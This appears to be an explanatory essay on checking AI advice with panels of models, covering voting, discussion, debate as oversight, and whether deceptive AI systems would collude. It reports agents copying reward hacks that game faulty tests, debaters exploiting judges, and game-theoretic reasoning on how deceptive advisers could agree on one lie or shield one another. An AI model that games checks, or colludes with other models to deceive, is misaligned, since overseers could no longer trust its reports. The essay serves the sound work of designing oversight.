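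Choosing s involves a similar trade-off. With s = 1, one safe model is enough to protect the user, but one hostile model can block every answer by giving it a probability of zero. With s = k, the procedure never abstains and returns an answer from a random model. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk for the same models and choice of s.

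### Where consensus sampling stops working

Consensus sampling requires access to the models' probabilities, which ordinary chat products don't show, and safe models that would often give the same answer in the same words. Two good advisers might each write a page recommending 300 milligrams, yet have almost no chance of producing each other's exact text. To work around this wording problem, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the final answer from short hints that larger models supply. They prove their results mathematically but do not test the method on real models.

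The bound is useful only if unsafe answers from the safe models are very rare. In a talk of the same name, Kalai (2025) gave the example of models that attackers can trick into unsafe answers perhaps 5% of the time. With ten attempts, the risk could then be as high as 50%. The method is better suited to sabotage, such as a hidden weakness that an attacker has trained one model to insert. To defeat the panel, the attacker would have to corrupt more than k − s models in the same way.

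Shared errors cause the same difficulty as these attacks. If the parent leaves out a unit and every model is likely to answer 660 milligrams, none of them is safe on that question. Risk also accumulates with use, so a limit of one unsafe answer in 100,000 allows up to about a 10% chance of at least one over 10,000 questions.

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the abstentions in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. Their version keeps the rejected answers. If all R attempts fail, it makes a shortlist of those that came closest to acceptance, then returns the one with the most support from the k − s models that favour it most. They compared the two methods in 8,000 simulated runs per setting, using probabilities from small Qwen models for the safe models and altered versions of them for the unsafe ones:

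| | Original | Never abstains | Original, unsafe models collude | Never abstains, unsafe models collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues describe this as a large gain in safety because they count every abstention as a failure. The second row, calculated by subtracting the other two from 100%, shows that the new version returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models. Someone who must have an answer would prefer the new version, since a smaller share of the answers it gives come from unsafe models. The parent, who can wait or ring a pharmacist, would be better off with the original.

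Neither row measures harm directly. An unsafe model can give a harmless answer, and the original procedure tends to accept its answers only when other models might have given them too. The new version's guarantee is also weaker where it matters most:

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models + (1 − Z)^R × risk of the fallback

The second term is small when the models overlap a lot, but in that case the original would rarely have abstained. In these simulations the original abstained in 72% of runs, so the new version presumably used its fallback about as often.

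### When the rule itself fails

Calculations about voting usually assume that the vote itself works. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, drop that assumption for a panel of three. If v is the chance that the voting system fails, and f is the chance that at least two advisers fail, then:

chance that the whole system fails ≈ v + (1 − v) × f

The voting system is a single point of failure, meaning that if it fails, the whole system fails, however reliable the advisers are. If the voting system fails 5% of the time and the advisers as a group fail 1% of the time, the whole system fails about 6% of the time, and better advisers could reduce that only to 5%.

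The voting system in a satellite compares a few electrical signals, but a panel of AI advisers needs software that can match 0.3 grams with 300 milligrams, extract a verdict from a page of prose and handle a missing reply. If a chairman model writes the final answer, as in LLM Council, its mistakes also count towards v.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested majority voting on a safety task. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model each read the official web pages for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical, and listed the hazard codes. The vote kept each code that a majority of the working models reported. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Excluding three lost calls, Gemini failed 7 times and Qwen 30 times, and the vote corrected 36 of those 37 failures.

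The one failure that voting did not prevent came from its fallback rule. A call to Gemini had failed, so the rule accepted a code only if both remaining models gave it. Qwen omitted one code, so the vote omitted it too, although GPT-5-mini had correctly included it. On this small test, using GPT-5-mini alone would have been slightly better than voting.

The researchers calculated how the panel's estimated failure rate would depend on how often a voting system fails in general, which they didn't measure. If the voting system failed 0.1% of the time, the panel's estimated failure rate would be between 3.6% and 6.2%. At 5%, it would be between 8.3% and 10.8%, little better than Gemini alone, at 8.2% to 12.6%. These ranges are probably too narrow because they are based on only nine chemicals.

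Anyone who relies on a rule should test it as thoroughly as they test the advisers, including how it handles a missing adviser. A veto rule, for instance, shouldn't count an adviser that timed out as having no objection. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a human reviewer instead of settling them by vote. They didn't test this, and they point out that the reviewer would sometimes fail too.

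## Settling a disagreement by argument

In the cold-remedy example, four advisers outvoted the only one that was right. The voting rules counted the fifth adviser's answer but ignored its reason. If the parent showed that reason to the other four, they might realise they had overlooked the cold remedy. But the fifth might also drop its objection after reading four confident replies.

Advisers can argue in two ways. In *discussion*, they read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree or run out of rounds. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers, and a human or AI judge chooses between them. Many papers with "multi-agent debate" in the title are about discussion in this sense.

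### One round of discussion

A typical discussion works like this:

1. Each adviser answers the question alone.
2. Each then receives the question again, along with its own last answer and everyone else's answers and reasons.
3. Each writes a new answer.
4. The advisers repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, and a majority vote settles whatever disagreement is left.

The result mixes the effect of the exchange with the effect of the vote. A panel that beats a single adviser after three rounds might have done just as well by voting on its first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made that comparison with panels of five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. Average accuracy was:

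| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting accounted for the improvement, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. For Qwen, the average difference between voting and two-round discussion came almost entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and discussion 76%. On the other six sets, both methods were right about 73% of the time. For Llama, voting was still about 2.5 points ahead when arithmetic was excluded.

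### Why an exchange may add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Each adviser has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, each adviser increases the weight of every answer by the number of advisers, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five advisers has a weight of 7 on the right answer, 300 milligrams, and 3 on the wrong one, 660. Each is right 70% of the time, so on average 3.5 of the five answers are right. After one round, an adviser's expected chance of being right is:

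(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 70%

The figure can rise or fall in any one discussion, to 80% if all five advisers happen to say 300 or to 47% if all five say 660. But the rises and falls cancel out, so further rounds don't help on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The exchange also makes the advisers' errors more alike, which weakens the vote. In this example, a majority of the five is right 83.7% of the time before the exchange and 82.6% after it.

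*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this theory alongside a proof by Hu and others that discussion can beat a majority vote. The two are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Advisers in Choi and colleagues' model only count answers, so a wrong answer sways them as much as a right one. If advisers could tell a good argument from a bad one, they would move towards the truth more often than away from it, and discussion would help. Choi and colleagues did get better results when they made right answers more influential, but a parent couldn't do this without already knowing which answers were right.

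### More agreement, less evidence

Discussion also gives each model more time to think, which might help even without the exchange. To separate these effects, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with "reflection", in which the same models reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. The study tested three small open-weight models, always in panels of three copies of the same model.

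Three rounds of discussion beat a vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models. For the third, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than after reflection. When the copies began with a 2–1 split and later all agreed, they chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

After twelve rounds of argument, 94% to 99% of the panels that began divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% after reflection. By the formula for effective votes, the three copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent advisers after argument, and between 1.70 and 2.10 after reflection. The range after argument corresponds to an error correlation ρ of at least 0.9.

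An adviser that changes its answer will usually explain why, but the explanation may have little to do with the change. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Between 49% and 65% of the final answers that changed during discussion already matched this immediate answer. For answers that changed during reflection, the range was 13% to 35%. The other advisers' reasoning did have an effect, which for one model was about twice that of their bare answers.

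Groups of people agree less readily than groups of AI agents. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from that person's first answer. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the agents in ordinary chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

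The agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the model couldn't rely on a familiar answer, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The agents' agreement did not always come from exchanging messages. Hiding the other agents' messages cut full agreement from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. All the agents ran on one model, and in reasoning mode they mostly reached the same answer on their own.

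### Where discussion has helped

The most favourable result comes from medicine. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025) put 325 sample questions from the US medical licensing exams to a "council" of five copies of GPT-4. If the copies disagreed, a facilitator, also using GPT-4, summarised their reasoning, wrote a question about the point that divided them, and asked them all to answer again. This continued until they agreed.

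The council's final answers were right on 308 questions (94.7%), and a majority vote on the first answers was right on 298 (91.7%). A separate breakdown in the paper gives a slightly smaller gain of eight questions, because discussion corrected 10 of 19 wrong majorities and overturned 2 of 46 right ones.

The facilitator's questions may explain why this worked better than passing answers around, but Shaikh and colleagues didn't test the council without them. They also didn't give the copies extra attempts without discussion, so some of the gain could come from the additional thinking.

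All five copies started with a wrong answer on ten questions, and the council got none of those right. On seven of the ten, the copies all gave the same wrong answer, so there was no discussion. Discussion can in principle produce a correct answer that no copy started with, but it did not do so on the other three.

Mixing models may help more than adding a facilitator. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges read a debate, choose between two answers and then discuss their choices. They had told about half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. After discussion, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a drop that could be chance, and rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven.

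Discussion should improve on a vote when judges in the minority abandon wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened in the mixed panels, where they abandoned wrong answers 27.8% of the time and right answers 11.1% of the time. Among the copies, they abandoned right answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%). However, the mixed judges also had different personas, so the difference may not be due entirely to the mix of models, and mixed panels of three showed no clear benefit.

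When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### The fact that only one adviser knows

So far every adviser has had the same information. Discussion should be most useful when they have different information, for example when one has read the label on the cold remedy and the others haven't.

Psychologists test this with a *hidden profile*, a puzzle in which the facts that everybody knows favour the wrong choice. Suppose four advisers have to choose between medicine A and medicine B. All four know the same two points in favour of A. Each also knows one point in favour of B that the others don't. If every point counts equally, each adviser prefers A by two points to one. But between them they have four points for B and two for A.

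In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four AI agents discussed choices of this kind about hiring, investment and property, then voted. There were 400 runs per model. Groups of Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

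*HiddenBench* (2025), an independent test of 15 models, produced a similar gap. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time.

The agents could evidently reason from the facts once they had them, so the failure was in the discussion. Anthropic compares this to human groups, where people either never mention what only they know or stop pressing the point once the others seem to agree.

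A vote without discussion would not help, because in a perfect hidden profile every adviser initially prefers the wrong option. Telling advisers to trust a lone dissenter would improve their results on hidden profiles but worsen them when the dissenter is lying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

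The single agent's success suggests a simpler approach of collecting the facts from all the advisers and giving them to one adviser that hasn't heard anyone's opinion.

### Copying a cheat

Advisers that read one another's work can pick up bad behaviour as well as wrong answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty automatic test, which no correct program could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a program that failed the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

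Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' programs. When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Models varied a great deal in how they responded to an accepted cheat in the record. One such cheat raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. For gpt-5.6-terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

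Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. This may be partly because honest programs always failed the test, and a teammate's cheat showed the others how to pass. A warning from an honest teammate was more effective. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But most agents ignored a warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

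In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and all of them involved code, so the percentages don't transfer to medical advice. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. This suggests that a parent who wants another opinion after a discussion has gone wrong would do better to start a new session.

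### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Discussion goes wrong when advisers give way too easily. In debate they can't, because each has to defend its side to the end.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make every part of a false case hold together, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. If an adviser argues for 660 milligrams, its opponent can point to the line where 44 pounds became 44 kilograms.

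The same idea could, in theory, work for arguments far too long to read. Suppose an answer depends on a million steps. One debater divides them into ten parts and vouches for each. The other picks the part it thinks is wrong, and they divide that part into ten in the same way. After six rounds, the judge has to check only the one step that is left.

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so three researchers tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes the test. Two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to a weaker judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. After six rounds, the judge was right 89% of the time, compared with 59% when the pixels were chosen at random.

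### The experiments of 2024

In two early experiments from 2022, human debaters argued about a text in one or two turns, but this did not improve the judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

In 2024, a group at Anthropic had models debate questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. When the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate, according to Quanta Magazine.

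Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of questions. Their paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared it with two alternatives on nine sets of questions, again with AI judges. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer the researchers have assigned it, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. In direct answering, the judge gets no help.

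Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but this was an easy comparison to win because half the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer with nobody to contradict them. Debate also beat direct answering when the debaters could quote from a text the judge hadn't seen, though the judge did at least as well when it read the text itself. On other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over direct answering.

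Debate was more useful when an adviser chose which answer to defend and chose wrongly. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were much better at rejecting the wrong answer in debate than in consultancy, although slightly worse at accepting a right one. This is closer to the parent's situation, since an adviser that recommends 660 milligrams has usually chosen that answer itself.

None of these results fully tests the theory, which predicts honest play only from debaters that have trained against a judge until neither can improve. Kenton and colleagues used models without further training. In one 2026 experiment, training by debate reduced reward hacking (cheating to get a good score). In another that year, it raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues consider debate a promising way to train models, but say that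 preventing such exploitation is still an open problem.

### What human judges do

An AI judge is only a stand-in for the person who has to act on the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Participants judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, and those who started with mainstream scientific views benefited most. When the consultant argued against this group's beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

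In one of the latest studies, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among several procedures. The topics were obscure developments in science and technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
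|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one person | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is probably real, but the final score is low. Judging from the percentages, 53 of 92 people were right after a debate, which isn't clearly better than the half expected from guessing between two statements. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, though the debate group had started ten points lower.

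Discussing the debate with other people did not further improve the judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before those conversations and 62.2% after. Taking a vote of the judges' separate verdicts was the better way to use a group, as it was for panels of AI advisers.

AI judges did not consistently improve on the same debates. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

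Debaters can also win with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories. They then rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, to include a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to fix the reader's opinion. Across 369 readers, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

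That figure may be too high for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. Only 30% of the readers correctly identified which side had used a trick. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, while the other readers chose it 63% of the time.

Readers were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order never changed within a story, so the stories where the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. A more useful hint is that readers who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

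### Flaws that nobody can find

The argument for debate assumes that the honest side can find the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but it may be unable to, even when it knows there is one.

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor of the number. Its opponent can run a quick test that proves the number is not prime, so it knows at least one of the 100 assertions is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and for a large enough number nobody knows a fast way to find them. The opponent therefore can't say which assertion to check. If it guesses, it will probably pick a true one and lose.

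In this case the judge could run the test too, but most questions can't be checked that way. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. It is serious because the liar can break a false answer into parts that all look sound without knowing where the flaw is either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the rules so that the opponent gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false part. In the example, it could give each of the 100 assertions a probability of 99%. On average, one of them would then be false, so the opponent has good grounds for rejecting the conclusion. The first debater has to challenge one of those probabilities, and the debate continues on that part. If the first debater can't locate the flaw, it can't show that any of the probabilities is far wrong.

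Under this scheme, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof requires a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Some sound arguments fail that condition, such as a long calculation in which every step has to be exactly right. In that case, 99% confidence in each of 100 steps isn't enough to accept the result.

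A debater could also win by learning what a particular judge tends to get wrong. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a varied jury would be harder to exploit. Their human voting results fit that idea, but their experiment included no attempt to exploit the jury.

### Answers first, then evidence, then argument

The experiments favour getting as much as possible from separate answers before any exchange, because an exchange can't be undone. For a parent whose advisers disagree, that suggests this order:

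1. Save every adviser's first answer before any of them sees another's.
2. If the answers conflict, ask each adviser, still separately, for the facts behind its answer and where they come from.
3. Give the combined list of facts to a capable adviser in a fresh session, without saying who gave which answer or how many agreed.
4. If the conflict remains, have two advisers argue the opposing answers, and look for a point of dispute that someone can check outside the conversation.

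None of these studies tested the whole sequence. The third step has the most direct support, from the single agents that solved the hidden profiles. It still depends on the facts being true, so the parent should check any that would change the decision. The fourth step has the weakest support when the judge can't check anything, so a parent in that position should ring the pharmacist instead.

If the advisers do discuss the question, the parent should judge the strength of the evidence by the answers saved before the discussion. When five advisers start out split four to one and end up unanimous, their agreement doesn't add a fifth independent vote.

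In the cold-remedy case, the second step might be enough. Four advisers would list the child's weight and the usual dose, and the fifth would add that the cold remedy contains the same drug. The parent could confirm this by reading the box.

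## Whether deceptive systems would back each other up

Most of the wrong answers so far have been honest mistakes. Suppose instead that the advisers have their own aims, and that each knows the child's limit is 300 milligrams but would prefer the parent to believe something else. A panel then protects the parent only if the advisers fail to agree on a lie. AI safety researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether deceptive systems would agree on one.

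### The same-lie argument

Stuart Armstrong made the hopeful case in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that isolated oracles would struggle to settle on the same lie, which they must do for the lie to work. An oracle that doesn't know what the others want can't tell which lie they would pick, but it can work out the truth and expect the others to do the same. It may therefore do best to answer truthfully even if it doesn't care about honesty.

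Armstrong thought this would work best if the oracles were quite different and did not know one another's motives. He generally saw little use in restricting what an oracle learns, since a superintelligent one could deduce a great deal from any question, but he made an exception for information about the other oracles' motives.

### A game with two advisers

Suppose two isolated advisers each tell a parent the limit for a single dose. If their answers conflict, the parent ignores both and neither adviser gains anything. If both correctly say 300 milligrams, each gains 1, perhaps because the parent will trust them again. If both give the same false figure, each gains L, which is more than 1.

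Telling the truth is stable, because an adviser that lies alone gains nothing. But any lie that both advisers tell is equally stable, and it benefits them more. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, and game theory alone doesn't predict which one the advisers will reach.

A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. Let r be the probability that B lies, and s the probability that a lying B picks the particular lie that A has in mind. A can expect to gain 1 − r from the truth and r × s × L from the lie, so lying pays only if:

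L > (1 − r) / (r × s)

If there are nine equally plausible false figures, s is 1/9. But one false figure may be a more obvious choice than the rest. When the question gives the child's weight as 44 pounds, both advisers may choose 660 milligrams, which looks like an innocent confusion of units. The table uses an assumed s of 80% for this case.

| Possible lies | L must exceed, if B lies half the time | L must exceed, if B lies 90% of the time |
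|---|---|---|
| Nine equally plausible figures | 9 | 1 |
| One obvious figure among several | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| Only one, as in a yes-or-no question | 1 | 0.11 |

When many lies are possible and none stands out, the truth is the easiest answer for deceptive systems to agree on. Most of this protection is lost if one lie is the obvious choice. If system A is fairly sure that system B will tell that lie, A does better to tell it too, even when the lie itself is worth less to A than the truth.

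Answers to yes-or-no questions are easy to compare, but each question has only one wrong answer, so two advisers who both lie will always agree. A parent who suspects deception should therefore ask what the limit is before asking whether 660 milligrams is within it. Armstrong's paper also suggests restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" to give it less room to manipulate people, but this restriction makes it harder to detect lies by comparing answers.

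Adding advisers doesn't always help either. If all n advisers must match and each decides independently, L must exceed the same fraction raised to the power n − 1. With five advisers that each lie half the time, the threshold rises to 6,561 when there are nine equally plausible lies, but only to 2.4 when there is an obvious one. If the other advisers are more likely to tell the obvious lie than the truth, a larger panel makes lying more attractive.

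Investigating conflicting answers can make honesty the better choice for A. Suppose an obvious lie is worth 3, B lies half the time, and a liar whose answer conflicts with B's loses c. A's expected value is then 1.2 − 0.6c from lying and 0.5 from telling the truth, so lying is worse once c exceeds about 1.2. The penalty deters only an adviser whose goals depend on what happens after it answers.

### Drexler's conditions

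Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, treats collusion as something that designers can make easy or hard. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds communication as a separate condition, which gives six:

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Collusion works even if it is partial | Collusion fails unless it is complete |
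| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Free between any two systems | Only through limited channels |
| Interaction | Repeated, with actions that others can observe | A single decision, with little to observe |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | All the systems share it | The systems lack it |

Drexler argues that designers have ordinary reasons to prefer the right-hand column. Competing systems produce better proposals, and varied critics find more faults. Developers commonly apply a fixed model to one problem after another, and if the model keeps no memory of earlier ones, each answer is a single decision.

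A parent can arrange some of this by using fresh sessions and systems from different companies. The aggregation rule also matters, because three colluding advisers out of five can win a majority vote, but all five would have to collude if the rule required unanimity. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since language models are trained on much of the same text and can probably infer that other models like them exist.

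The list is based on plausible reasoning, not measurements. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, would still like to support work on general results about how similarity, communication and the number of agents affect collusion.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, doubts that adding systems helps. Paul Christiano's 2015 essay *On heterogeneous objectives* quotes his advice to anyone who can't accomplish a goal safely with one AI: "don't imagine you can do it safely with 2 or more AIs".

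When Drexler restated his case on an online forum, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine twenty systems much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thought it showed a certain hubris to expect that people could make them betray one another anyway. The systems might not need to exchange messages, because each could simulate a range of systems that the others might be and cooperate if enough of those would cooperate too.

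Deceptive systems wouldn't need to want the same things to back each other up. Two systems with unrelated aims might both prefer an even chance of getting their way to the certainty that people would switch them off. Yudkowsky allowed that systems with exactly opposite aims might betray each other, but he doubted that anyone could build such a pair with current training methods. Armstrong also came to worry that systems could cooperate without communicating. His later post *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that this would defeat some designs that rely on limiting what each oracle can say.

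Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, answers that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", not general remarks about smart entities. He also rejects the idea of twenty minds with their own plans. He sees intelligence as a property, like the capacity to solve problems, and thinks a system can have a great deal of it without being a unified agent that pursues goals in the world. He points to language models, which can simulate people with goals although their developers trained them to predict text.

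Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof, and agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector. He also found it plausible that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but questioned whether they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thought the weaker systems could, by helping people design and test defences.

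Drexler is right that systems with an incentive to collude won't necessarily manage to. But he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and he says that an example of one that fails doesn't refute this. Adam Jermyn, another participant, pointed out that someone choosing a panel needs to know how likely collusion is in that particular panel, but neither side offered an estimate.

### Whether advisers can predict one another

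Yudkowsky's argument depends on each system predicting well what the others will do. Even ideal reasoners find this hard in some games. *Acausal trade*, a LessWrong reference page, describes a game in which a player wins a billion dollars only by being the only one to ask for it. If twenty players reason alike and can't communicate, each does best by asking with a probability of one in twenty. Exactly one player then asks only 38% of the time. Telling the same lie is easier for players who reason alike, because it requires them all to make the same choice.

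The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people often manage this by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a *focal point*. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 tend to say 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

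When told only to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to match, they did about as well as the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group. Models from the same family matched substantially more often than models from different families.

Longer reasoning didn't help. One model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. This suggests that much of the matching came from habits the models shared rather than from working out what another model would do. The models also favoured options in the middle of a range, whereas people relied on cultural cues, so a lie that seems obvious to two models may not seem obvious to the parent.

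None of these games involved deception, and most of the detailed results come from open-weight models. The results suggest that current models can make matching choices without communicating, though unreliably, but they can't show what systems far more capable than people would do.

### Copies of one model

AI systems can most easily predict each other's choices when they are copies. Jermyn argued to Drexler that one copy may have no reason to expose another if it predicts that the other will make the same choice.

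The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two advisers have each told a lie, and each can expose the other or stay quiet. If both stay quiet, each gains 3, and if both expose, each gains 1. If only one exposes, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Exposing gains an adviser more whatever the other does. But an adviser may treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. If it assigns probability q to the other making the same choice, its expected gain is 3q from staying quiet and q + 5(1 − q) from exposing. Staying quiet is then better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

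*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models on a one-round prisoner's dilemma. All except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them. Six models always betrayed a player with 0% similarity and always cooperated with one at 100%, switching fully somewhere between 60% and 80%. Some models cooperated much less when the message described differences instead of similarities.

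The study used only ten answers per decision, and cooperating in an abstract game is very different from covering up a lie. But the result supports Drexler's view that similarity helps collusion, and it gives a parent a reason not to tell an adviser which other systems are on the panel.

Drexler conceded much of Jermyn's point. He wrote that copies will always "collude" in the trivial sense of giving the same, possibly deceptive, response to the same input, and that they might also support one another when their inputs differ. He said that for some purposes designers have to treat several copies as a single source of information. He added that restricting communication can still stop copies from coordinating on anything that requires new shared knowledge.

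If three of a panel's five products run on the same underlying model, the panel has only three sources. A majority vote among the products would give that one model control of the answer.

### Whether advisers have lasting goals

Christiano's essay uses a game between two agents to show why this matters. Each day, each agent can steal a cookie, which is worth 1. The other agent can interfere, in which case it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. It seems that neither should ever steal, since each gains by stopping the other.

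If the agents meet every day, though, they can reach an understanding that each will let the other steal, and that if one breaks it, the other will interfere from then on. An agent gains 1 a day by keeping to this understanding, while breaking it brings 2 on the first day, 1 from its own theft and 1 from interfering, and nothing afterwards. If the game continues to another day with probability δ, keeping to the understanding is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total on average, which is more than 2 whenever δ is above one half.

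An agent that cares only about today would take the 2. Christiano argues that standard training produces this kind of agent, because it adjusts a model towards whatever would have scored better in the current situation. A model that allowed a theft would have scored better by interfering, so training pushes it to interfere, even if that leaves it worse off on later days.

He limits this argument to systems that pursue an immediate objective. He would not rely on several agents with conflicting long-term aims, because they may settle on a compromise that suits them. He recognises that training might accidentally produce a system with such aims, though in 2015 he saw little reason to think it likely.

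There is little evidence so far on whether deceptive systems would back each other up. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), choices in cooperation games vary between models, and extra information in the prompt can change them fairly easily. That doesn't look like the behaviour of systems with firm goals, but a game played for imaginary points may not reveal a system's goals. Fresh sessions give only partial protection. They remove an adviser's memory of earlier answers, but a model that acquired a lasting aim in training could have it in every session.

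### Whether one honest adviser is enough

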